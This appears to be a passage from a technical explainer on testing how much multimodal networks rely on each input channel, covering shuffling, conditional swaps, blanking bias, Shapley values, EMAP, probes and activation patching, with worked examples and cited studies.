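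The factor of 3 is arbitrary, because any factor c would fit the training data equally well and give a swapped error of 2c². Training that favours small weights would lead to the average of x₁ and x₂, with a swapped error of 0.5. A deep network has no single factor like this, but its training also does not determine how it behaves on mismatched inputs.

### How flexible models extrapolate

Hooker and Mentch argue that shuffling gives misleading results when the inputs depend on each other and the model is flexible. They tested this on artificial data where they knew the right ranking of the inputs. The value to predict was a weighted sum of ten inputs between 0 and 1, plus a little noise. The first five inputs had a weight of 1, the sixth had a weight of 0, and the rest had weights of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. The inputs were independent, except that the first two had a correlation setting of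 0 in one version of the data and 0.9 in the other.

They trained linear models, random forests and small neural networks on 2,000 examples and ranked the inputs by shuffling. Without the correlation, all three kinds of model gave the right order. With it, the linear models still gave the right order, but the forests and neural networks ranked the first two inputs above the three others of equal weight, and often above the input with a weight of 1.2. At high correlation, the distortion shrank with more data but remained with 5,000 examples.

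Linear models gave a good result in the simulation because the two related inputs differed enough for training to find the right weights. The network in the worked case is also linear, but x₁ and x₂ are always equal, so its weights are arbitrary. The score still reflects those weights correctly, since shuffling an input with weight β raises a linear model's squared error by 2β² times the input's variance, or 18 times the variance for a weight of −3.

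A second simulation used a forest and data in which the answer depended only on x₁, while x₂ was merely correlated with x₁. Each tree in a forest sorts the training examples into groups, called leaves, and predicts the average answer in the leaf where an input lands. Shuffling x₂ creates inputs with a high x₁ and a low x₂, for which there are hardly any training examples. Some trees put such an input in a leaf with examples in which both values are high, and others put it in a leaf with examples in which both are low. The prediction therefore changes with x₂, so x₂ looks important even though it has no effect on the answer.

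Neural networks fail in a less regular way. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on data of this kind and found that their predictions varied much more away from the data than near it. This variation adds error whenever shuffling moves an input into a region with no data.

The example with real data is less conclusive. In records of hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high in importance when its values were shuffled, but low when the random forest was retrained on the shuffled data. Extrapolation could explain the difference, but so could redundancy, because a retrained forest can infer much about the temperature from the time of year.

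### When the large drop is the right answer

The network in the worked case does depend on x₂, and its error of 18 is real. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), who criticize free shuffling, cite a proof that supports this in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. It shows that if shuffling a feature changes a model's output at all, on average, then the output depends on that feature.

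Faults can also produce mismatched pairs. A frozen camera keeps sending a clean but outdated picture while the LiDAR points stay current. The 2022 driving benchmark simulated this with out-of-date frames. An engineer needs to know that a network fails in this situation, whatever the reason, so the large drop is a fair warning. But it explains normal operation poorly, because on every input that working sensors can record, the network with an error of 18 behaves exactly like one that never receives x₂.

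The drop can forecast the harm only for faults that resemble a swap. If x₂ sticks at its average value, the error is 9. If it gains noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the error is 0.09. An outdated camera frame usually shows much the same street as the current one, so it should do less harm than a frame from a random drive.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues distinguish explaining the model from explaining the data, and here the choice between them depends on which donors (the examples that supply the replacement values) are used. Choosing donors at random tests the network on all combinations of inputs, including those that never occur. Choosing donors that preserve the relation between the channels tests it only on realistic combinations, but the score then depends on how the channels are related in the data as well as on the network.

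### Matching the donor to the intact channel

Conditional swapping takes the second approach. To score NIR, one chooses a donor whose RGB image resembles the example's and replaces only the example's NIR image with the donor's. In the worked case, a donor with the same x₁ also has the same x₂, so the swap changes nothing and the error stays at 0.

The error also stays at 0 for the network that computes x₂ and uses nothing else. The same happens to Network B, which told lawns from tennis courts by NIR alone. A donor that looks like a lawn in RGB is also a lawn in NIR, so Network B still gets every tile right, whereas random donors lower its accuracy by 50 points. A conditional score measures only the information that the other channels lack, so a redundant channel scores near zero however heavily the network relies on it.

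For linear models, Hooker and Mentch give the size of the effect:

ordinary score = 2β² × Var(x)

conditional score = 2β² × Var(x, given the other inputs)

In Borgonovo and colleagues' ten-number example, the first input has an ordinary score of 0.1667 whether or not it is correlated with the second. They calculate that its conditional score falls to 0.0332 when the correlation is 0.9, although its weight is still 1. They call this lower score the ground truth. It correctly measures how much the input adds to the others, but it would be a misleading description of the weight the model gives the input.

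Borgonovo and colleagues propose two ways to make realistic replacements in tables of numbers. The first builds on conditional model reliance, an idea of Fisher and colleagues:

1. Predict the feature from all the other features.
2. Subtract the prediction from the real value. The remainder is the part that the other features don't explain.
3. Shuffle these remainders among the examples.
4. Add each shuffled remainder to the prediction for its new example.

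The result can still lie outside the range of real values. Borgonovo and colleagues therefore use ranks to convert every feature to a scale on which its values follow a bell curve, carry out the four steps on that scale, and convert the result back. They prove that the new examples follow the same distribution as the real ones if the relations between features follow a Gaussian copula. Their second method uses the same scale but generates knockoffs, artificial copies of the features designed to preserve the relations between them.

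On the ten-number example, both methods came close to the calculated scores for linear models and neural networks, and varied more for forests. The methods differed much more on a dataset of Boston house values, with a linear regression that also included products of pairs of features. Shuffling ZN, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised the squared error by about 220, compared with 0.72 under conditional model reliance. The house values have a variance of about 84, so even for a perfect model that relied entirely on ZN, shuffling would raise the error by only twice that, or 169. Most of the 220 must therefore be due to extrapolation or to errors that cancel on real data.

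But with knockoffs it was still 54. Both methods are meant to produce realistic values, so a conditional score depends on the method used to generate the replacements.

The forest was the least affected model on the house data, whereas the linear model did best in Hooker and Mentch's simulation. The products in the regression probably explain this, since they can grow without limit when shuffling creates odd combinations of features. A forest's prediction is an average of training answers, so it stays within their range. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so extrapolation can't inflate a classifier's score as much as it inflated the score for ZN.

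### Finding matched donors for images

An NIR image has too many pixels to treat each one as a feature in a table, but one could search for donors instead. The "exemplar" technique in *Increasing the Robustness of Model Predictions to Missing Sensors in Earth Observation* replaces a failed sensor's data with data from a training example that resembles the current one in the remaining sensors. Its purpose is to keep predictions accurate, but the same search could find donors for a conditional swap test.

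The hard part is deciding how close the match should be. If the donors are too different, many of the pairs are still impossible. If they are nearly identical, such as two pictures of the same airport a week apart, the swap hardly changes the input. In segmentation the donor would have to match at every pixel, so it may be more practical to train a second network to generate a plausible NIR image from RGB. Every version needs another model of how the channels go together. As Hooker and Mentch put it in the title of the 2021 journal version of their paper, written with Siyu Zhou, variable importance "requires at least one more model".

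Swapping in a channel from another example of the same class, as Hu and colleagues did, is an easier partial check, because it mismatches the channels without changing the class. Their early-fusion network for tweets lost no accuracy when they swapped text this way, so the mismatch between text and picture did no harm by itself. A network could still extrapolate when the classes differ, because a fighter in RGB paired with an airliner in NIR is a stranger input than two different fighters.

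### A test for unreliable scores

*TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) describes a test for random forests that can detect extrapolation before spending compute on a conditional score. It measures how far a shuffled input lies from the training examples that share its leaves, which the forest uses to make its prediction. Some distance is normal, so Foote and Krizanc add a column of random numbers to the data before training and shuffle that column for comparison. The random column is unrelated to everything else, so shuffling it can't create unrealistic combinations. If shuffling a real feature gives clearly larger distances than shuffling the random column, the test flags the feature's score as unreliable.

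In simulations with 500 examples, the test flagged two features with a correlation of 0.75, with p-values of about 0.0001 to 0.0002. The median p-values for the independent features were above 0.5. The test also flagged the sine and cosine of a random angle, which are uncorrelated even though each almost completely determines the other. When six of eight features formed two correlated groups, the two independent features ranked last under ordinary shuffling and first under conditional shuffling.

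Foote and Krizanc treat the conditional score as the true importance, which makes the ordinary score look worse than it is. Redundancy alone can make the two scores differ, as in the linear model with scores of 0.1667 and 0.0332. A low p-value shows that shuffling moves inputs away from the data, but the forest's predictions on those inputs may still be reasonable.

The test can't be applied directly to an image channel. It needs the leaves of a forest, and it loses power as the number of features grows, because the distances between examples become more alike. In simulations with up to 250 features, the p-values for dependent features rose until the test no longer flagged them. A 224-by-224-pixel NIR image has 50,176 values. Foote and Krizanc recommend compressing the data to a few features first.

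One could train a small classifier to tell real RGB and NIR pairs from swapped ones. If the classifier did no better than guessing, the swapped pairs would probably be realistic enough for the test. With images of the ground, it would almost certainly succeed, because roads and shorelines in the swapped pairs would not line up.

### Blanked regions and blanked channels

Blanking a channel needs no donor, but a blank is also unlike the training data. The same problem arises when researchers black out parts of a photograph to see which parts a network needs, as they often do. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied it in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* by blacking out 16 × 16 pixel squares in ImageNet photographs and recording how the predictions changed.

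When half of the squares were black, a ResNet-50 often predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton". It seemed to respond to the pattern of black squares rather than the rest of the picture. Once a quarter of the squares were black, its predictions had little to do with the original image, and they changed quickly even when the least relevant squares were blacked out first. The drop therefore greatly overstated how much the network relied on those squares.

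Filling the squares with the average colour or with random colours had much the same effect as blacking them out. Blurring them caused less bias but left some of their content visible. Retraining the ResNet on images with half of the squares blacked out reduced the bias. So did using a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and can leave some of them out. The transformer mostly kept its original answers.

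These results apply only partly to a blanked channel, because Jain and colleagues removed regions and never a whole band or sensor. A uniformly black NIR image has no grid of squares that a network could misclassify as a crossword. The bias was also weaker for very large squares, which are closer to a fully blanked channel. Scattered zeros did disproportionate harm in the depth maps of Liao and colleagues, which fits this pattern.

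A blank channel can still bias the output. In a late-fusion network, the NIR branch turns every blank image into the same 512 feature values. If these values resemble the features of one class, they push every prediction towards that class. In an early-fusion network, the constant band shifts the signals in the first layer, and later layers may respond to the shift in ways that training never corrected.

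A network's score can also collapse after a channel is blanked even when the task can be done without that channel. Mena and colleagues' OOD-f network scored only 27.1 on tree species without the aerial photograph, but a network trained only on the optical satellite images scored 65.8. Those images were among OOD-f's remaining sources, so it had enough information to do well but failed to use it. Unfamiliar blanks don't obviously explain the collapse, because OOD-f had trained with missing sources.

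One can measure the bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class with and without blanking. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, use

bias = Σ q × ln(q / p)

where p is the share of intact inputs that the network assigns to a class, q is the share after blanking, and the sum runs over the classes. Suppose a network labels half of the intact tiles as lawns and half as courts. If blanking NIR changes this to 90% and 10%, the bias is 0.37. It would be zero if the shares stayed the same, even if many individual answers changed.

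Sridhar and colleagues found this bias in models for images, text and tables. One network detected a tumour in a brain scan but classified the scan as healthy when they masked irrelevant parts and left the tumour visible. To correct this, they kept the network fixed and trained only a linear adjustment of its output scores, so that its predictions on masked inputs matched those on intact ones. This reduced the bias, often as much as retraining the whole network did.

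The same correction could help interpret a blanked channel. One would fit it on validation images with NIR blanked, then measure how much of the lost accuracy it restores on test images blanked the same way. The correction has no access to NIR, so any accuracy it restores can't have required information from that channel. If one class is much more common than the others, the correction might raise accuracy by predicting that class more often, so averaging per-class accuracy would be better.

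## Which further tests come closer to showing internal use?

Corrupting one channel at a time can miss the network's use of a channel when other channels can compensate for it, and can exaggerate a channel's role when the replacement creates an impossible input. Other tests partly address these problems. The simplest still use only inputs and outputs but test every combination of channels. Others compare the network with a retrained one, separate the channels' joint effects from their individual effects, or read and replace the network's intermediate values.

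### Corrupting every combination of channels

Two channels, a and b, give four conditions: both intact, only a intact, only b intact, and neither. To find a channel's Shapley value, start with neither channel, restore them one at a time in both possible orders, and average what the channel adds:

Shapley(a) = ½ × [Acc(a, b) − Acc(b)] + ½ × [Acc(a) − Acc(none)]

The first bracket is the fall in accuracy from corrupting only a. The second is the accuracy a adds by itself, which Madaan and colleagues measured. The values for a and b always add up to the total gain, Acc(a, b) − Acc(none).

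Suppose a task needs both channels, so that accuracy is 100% with both intact and 50% otherwise. The first bracket is 50 and the second is 0, so each channel gets 25 points. The table compares this with a network that gets every answer right from either channel alone.

| | Neither | Only a | Only b | Both | Fall when one is corrupted | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
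| Needs both channels | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50 | 25 | +50 |
| Either is enough | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 25 | −50 |

The Shapley values are the same in both rows, although the two networks behave in opposite ways. Only the interaction, calculated from the four accuracies as before, distinguishes the networks. Hu and colleagues report it alongside the Shapley values and call it the cooperation score.

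The result also depends on what replaces a missing channel. In network C, from the example of lawns and tennis courts, the RGB score counts double and always overrides the NIR score, so swapping gives NIR a Shapley value of zero. If a blank RGB image produced a score of 0, the network would classify every tile correctly from the NIR score alone, giving NIR a Shapley value of 25 points. Blanking would then distinguish network C from network A, which ignores NIR.

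Hu and colleagues replace a single missing channel with zeros. When both channels are missing, they instead use the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, because a network that receives only zeros always gives the same answer, and which answer that is depends on chance in training. On CMU-MOSEI, where the network judges the sentiment of speakers in videos from sound and transcript, their early-fusion network was right 80.2% of the time. Their published scores imply that blanking the transcript lowered accuracy to 71.0%, the same as always answering "positive", while swapping it lowered accuracy to 62.8%. The transcript therefore seems to matter almost twice as much under swapping as under blanking.

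Testing every combination of corrupted and intact channels requires no access to the network's interior, but the number of conditions doubles with each added channel. Four sensors require 16 conditions, and 11 separate bands require 2,048. The results still describe only the network's behaviour, so they can't show where or how it combines its channels.

### Retraining without the channel

Retraining measures how useful a channel is rather than how much a particular network relies on it. The sentence pairs from Hu and colleagues show how much the two can differ.

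| Network | Early fusion | Late fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on both sentences | 82.5% | 69.8% |
| Same network, first sentence swapped | 47.1% | 64.9% |
| New network trained on the second sentence alone | 66.3% | 66.3% |

Swapping the first sentence lowered the early-fusion network's accuracy by 35.4 points, but a new network trained without that sentence scored only 16.2 points lower than the original. The second sentence could have supported the other 19 points, but the early-fusion network did not get them from it when the first sentence was wrong. Both differences are small for the late-fusion network, so it gained little from having the first sentence, although the task is about how the two sentences relate.

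A channel can also carry information that adds almost nothing to the others. On the tweets, a network trained on images alone reached 42.0% accuracy, compared with about 33% for guessing. Adding the images to the text raised accuracy only from 94.9% to 95.0%, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance in training.

The test needs the training data and enough computing power for several runs with the channel and several without it.

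### Measuring what the channels do together

The interaction in accuracy does not show whether the network itself combines the channels. Network C only adds two scores, yet its interaction with blanking is −50 points because the two channels are redundant. Hessel and Lee (2020) instead proposed a test on the network's outputs, the empirical multimodally-additive function projection (EMAP). Hu and colleagues describe EMAP as building a version of the network without the cooperation between channels and comparing its performance with the original network's.

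For an output score f, the additive version is

f_add(a, b) = (average of f with a fixed) + (average of f with b fixed) − (average of f over all pairs)

The first average pairs the example's own a with the b of every test example, and the second does the reverse. In this version, the effect of one channel cannot depend on the content of the other. For network C, f_add equals f, so EMAP finds no interaction. A different network might output +1 when two numbers have the same sign and −1 when their signs differ. Whatever the sign of one number, half of its partners give +1 and half give −1, so every average is zero. The additive version's accuracy is therefore 50%, no better than guessing, compared with 100% for the original network.

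EMAP needs the network's output for every pair of test examples, or 4 million pairs for 2,000 images. With late fusion, each branch can run only 2,000 times, and only the small final network has to run for every pair. Most of the pairs are mismatched, so EMAP is subject to the same extrapolation errors as swapping. An additive network may rely heavily on both channels, so finding no interaction doesn't show whether either channel matters.

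Counterfactual modality attribution, a method from August 2026, explains single predictions. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, designed it for classifiers that take an image and a text:

1. Two generative models, one for images and one for text, propose small edits. A search looks for edits that change the predicted class.
2. The method combines the original and edited versions into four inputs, and records the log-odds of the original prediction for each, ln(p / (1 − p)).
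3. It starts from the input with both parts edited. Restoring only the original image gives the image effect, and restoring only the original text gives the text effect. Whatever remains of the total change is the interaction.

Ordinary Shapley values divide the interaction equally between the channels, whereas this method keeps it separate. If accuracy were used instead of log-odds, this method would give the task that needs both channels 0 points for each channel and 50 for the interaction, while Shapley values would give each channel 25.

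Hasić and colleagues tested the method on classifiers whose correct answer depended only on a picture of a digit or only on a number in the text. The method ranked the right channel first for all 100 inputs to each classifier. On average, it gave the image 87.7% of the attribution when only the image mattered, and the text 88.5% when only the text mattered. The accuracy-based score of Hu and colleagues assigned 87.8% to interaction for the classifier that needed only the image. This may be because blanking the text broke the classifier, which always receives some text.

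Edits can also show which content a prediction depends on. In a set of chest X-rays with written reports, Hasić and colleagues stamped a hospital marker on some images and trained a classifier to treat it as a sign of abnormality. The image's average share of the attribution was 18.8% without the marker and 77.7% with it. In one published case, removing the marker changed the prediction from abnormal to normal, while editing only the text left it unchanged. This is good evidence that this prediction depended on the marker.

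In another of the paper's tests, the researchers gradually destroyed one channel and saw the attribution move to the other. They caution that this demonstrates sensitivity to corruption but does not establish faithfulness, meaning that the explanation matches what the network actually computes. Once a channel is completely destroyed, it is identical in all four inputs, so its own effect and the interaction must both be zero. The intact channel then gets 100% of the attribution however the network works, as long as it has any effect.

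The method needs only class scores, but generating the edits takes 45 to 71 seconds per input on one graphics processor. For satellite images, someone would also have to train a generator of plausible near-infrared images.

### Reading information inside the network

A network's internal values, or activations, change with every input. Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*, measure how much the activations for image and text each reveal about the output. They group similar activations into clusters and divide the information into four parts: unique to the text (U₁), unique to the image (U₂), available from either (redundant), and available only from both together (synergistic). The score for text is

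text contribution = U₁ / (U₁ + U₂)

This score uses only the unique information in each channel, so it leaves out the redundant and synergistic information that makes channels hard to separate. It is undefined (0/0) for the task that needs both channels, where all the information is synergistic, and for two identical channels.

The published results are also hard to interpret. Adding noise to the images raised the image's share from 42.6% to 44.9%, although noise should reduce the information in them. Replacing the text with meaningless filler lowered the text's share from 57.4% to 52.3%, but the accompanying discussion describes an increase. In one worked example, the unique information is 0.277 for text and 0.857 for the image, which would make the text's share 24%, but the listed share is 57%. Even if these problems were resolved, the method would measure a statistical association, because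 it doesn't test how changing an activation affects the answer.

A probe, a small model trained to read a particular fact from a network's activations, has the same limit. In *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, Rahman (2026) used a linear probe to read the order of video frames inside Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that takes video and text. The probe scored 0.27 on the activations entering layer 3 and 0.84 by layer 20, so the order becomes much easier to read in the middle of the network.

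A successful probe shows that information is present, but the network may not use it. Suppose the first layer of a classifier computes the average brightness of the NIR image, and every later layer gives that number a weight of zero. A probe could read the brightness perfectly, even though the brightness never affects the classifier's answer.

Rahman also ran a test that shows use. A video model can tell the order of frames from the pictures or from position numbers that it attaches to them. Rahman reversed the frames but kept the position numbers in forward order, then asked which way something moved, with four possible answers. Qwen3-VL-8B described the reversed motion 65% of the time and the forward motion 5% of the time. Molmo2-8B, another video model, described the reversed motion 8% of the time and the forward motion 67% of the time. Qwen3-VL-8B therefore follows the pictures and Molmo2-8B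 follows the position numbers, even though both gain about equally from seeing the whole video instead of one frame.

The same kind of scoring would improve the swap test with almost no extra work. After replacing the NIR channel in one aircraft's picture with that of another aircraft, one could count how often the classifier predicts the second aircraft's role. That prediction suggests that the network relies on NIR, whereas a role that belongs to neither aircraft suggests that the mismatch disrupted the classification.

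### Replacing activations

In activation replacement, also called activation patching, a researcher stores the activations from one input, runs the network on another, and overwrites some of the new activations with the stored ones. If the answer moves towards the network's answer for the first input, the inserted activations carried information that the later layers use.

How much swapping internal values adds to an input test depends on the network's design. In late fusion, the final layers receive nothing from the NIR image except the output of the NIR branch, which is 512 numbers in the classifiers of Godfrey and colleagues. Swapping the NIR image therefore has exactly the same effect as swapping those 512 numbers. The input test shows how the final layers respond to the numbers, but not how the 34-layer branch produced them.

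Replacing the whole output of an earlier layer in the branch gives the same result, because everything later in the branch depends on it. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) confirms this for a model's image-processing part, where restoring the clean output of a whole block reproduced the clean result exactly in every run. To learn what happens within a branch, one has to replace only part of a layer, such as 64 of the 512 features or one region of the image.

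In early fusion, no later activation belongs to NIR alone. One can corrupt the NIR image, restore a few activations to their clean values, and measure how much of the damage disappears:

share restored = (M_restored − M_corrupted) / (M_clean − M_corrupted)

Here M is the network's score for the correct answer minus its score for a wrong one. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this approach on models that take images and text. It adds enough noise to the image to reduce accuracy to chance, then restores one component at a time.

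### An experiment with two routes

In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) traced how image information reaches the answer in Qwen3-VL-4B. The model keeps separate activations for each piece of the image and each piece of the question, and produces its answer at the last position. Image information can reach that position directly or pass through the question positions first.

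The researchers took pairs of images with different correct answers to the same question. They ran the model on one image and replaced the activations at the question positions, in all layers, with those from the other. The two routes then carried conflicting information, and the answer showed which one the model followed. In a separate test with normal activations, they blocked one connection at a time. The tasks were to name an object, say how two objects lie relative to each other, or say where an object is in the picture.

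| Images and task | Answer follows question positions | Answer follows image positions | Change in accuracy when the last position can't read the image | Change when question positions can't read the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, naming | 0% | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Shapes, relation | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0.0 | −10.5 |
| Shapes, location | 0% | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Photographs, naming | 3.3% | 96.7% | +1.4 | −2.7 |
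| Photographs, relation | 91.4% | 8.6% | −1.5 | −34.9 |
| Photographs, location | 89.9% | 10.1% | +3.6 | −18.3 |

The model almost always followed the direct route when naming objects. But blocking that route did no harm, because the model could answer through the question positions instead. Salazar and colleagues confirmed this by feeding the model an image of pure noise and inserting the question activations from the original image. The model still named 100% of the shapes and 81.9% of the photographed objects correctly.

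They conclude that blocking a route shows what a model could do, which may differ from what it normally does. A researcher who had only blocked connections would have judged the direct route unimportant for naming objects. But a test that puts routes in conflict can miss a route that contributes without deciding the answer. In network C, for example, NIR loses every conflict with RGB but still contributes to every total. Similarly, the question positions might add some support to an answer that the direct route decides.

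### When later layers seem to compensate

Researchers had already seen a weaker form of this in models that take only text. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer, a later one increased its effect. This compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where downstream changes restored about 70% of the lost score for the answer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same compensation in several models but described it as imperfect and noisy.

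In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that no backup mechanism switches on when a component fails. Suppose an early unit adds 3 points of evidence for the right answer, and a later unit always subtracts a third of whatever the early one adds, leaving 2 points. Deleting the early unit removes both effects, so the evidence falls by 2 points instead of 3. The later unit seems to have made up for 1 of the 3 lost points, although it followed the same rule throughout.

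To test this, they varied the strength of an early signal in four language models that were judging statements true or false. If a later unit follows a fixed rule, its contribution should lie on a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × λ

λ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. A negative slope γ means the unit opposes the signal. Of the 81 later units the researchers tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at other values fairly well. The researchers had selected these units for their connection with words for true and false, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

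The results of Salazar and colleagues partly fit this view, because the question positions already held the information needed to name the object before anyone blocked the direct route. Either way, a small loss after removing a component can understate what that component normally does.

Inserting a value from another input and deleting a value can give different results. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) attributes this difference to redundancy. Suppose a network adds three internal signals to a constant of 1.5 and answers "lawn" if the total is positive. When the input is a court, each signal is −1 and the total is −1.5. Replacing one signal with the +1 that a lawn produces raises the total to 0.5 and changes the answer. Deleting one signal raises the total only to −0.5, so the answer stays the same.

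Replacing activations layer by layer can show roughly where a network processes an input. In *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision–Language Models*, Chowdhury, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) replaced the results of computations at the image positions with fixed averages. They worked forwards from the first layer, then backwards from the last. Accuracy held up well in many early and late layers but fell much more when the replacement reached the middle, around layers 14 to 21 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Because the image's original activations could still pass through the untouched connections between layers, the good accuracy in early layers doesn't mean that the model could do without the image.

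They then chose an early group and a late group of layers such that replacing either group lowered accuracy by no more than 3% on validation examples. Replacing both groups at once kept about 94% of the original accuracy across four models. The combined loss was about twice the limit for each group, so testing the groups separately would have understated it.

Activation replacement needs access to the network's internals and carefully matched inputs, and it can only move information that the activations contain. Rahman could not use it to decide between pictures and position numbers, because the model applies the position numbers again in every layer. Activation replacement can show that a network uses certain values on the tested inputs, but the network may use another route on other inputs. For example, when Salazar and colleagues listed the possible answers in the question, object naming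 shifted towards the question positions.

The table lists the least evidence that each kind of claim needs.

| Claim | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|
| This network loses accuracy when NIR has a certain fault | Tests with that fault in NIR alone, at realistic strengths |
| This network's output depends on NIR | A reliable change in its output scores when only NIR changes |
| NIR accounts for a certain share of the accuracy | Tests of every combination of channels, with the replacement method and the interaction stated |
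| NIR is worth having for this task | Several networks of the same design, trained with and without NIR |
| The network does more than add up separate evidence from RGB and NIR | A comparison with an additive version of its outputs, such as EMAP, and a check that mismatched pairs do not explain the difference |
| A certain detail in the NIR image determined this prediction | An edit to that detail alone that changes the prediction, and similar edits elsewhere that do not |
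| A layer contains information from NIR | A probe that reads it from examples not used to train the probe |
| Later layers use that information | Replacement of those activations with another example's, which moves the answer towards that example |
| The network needs a particular internal route | Blocking that route lowers performance, and a control shows that the block itself did not cause the harm |
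| The network does not use NIR at all | No change in its output scores for any NIR image, whether RGB is intact, swapped or blank, or proof from the weights that NIR cannot affect the output |
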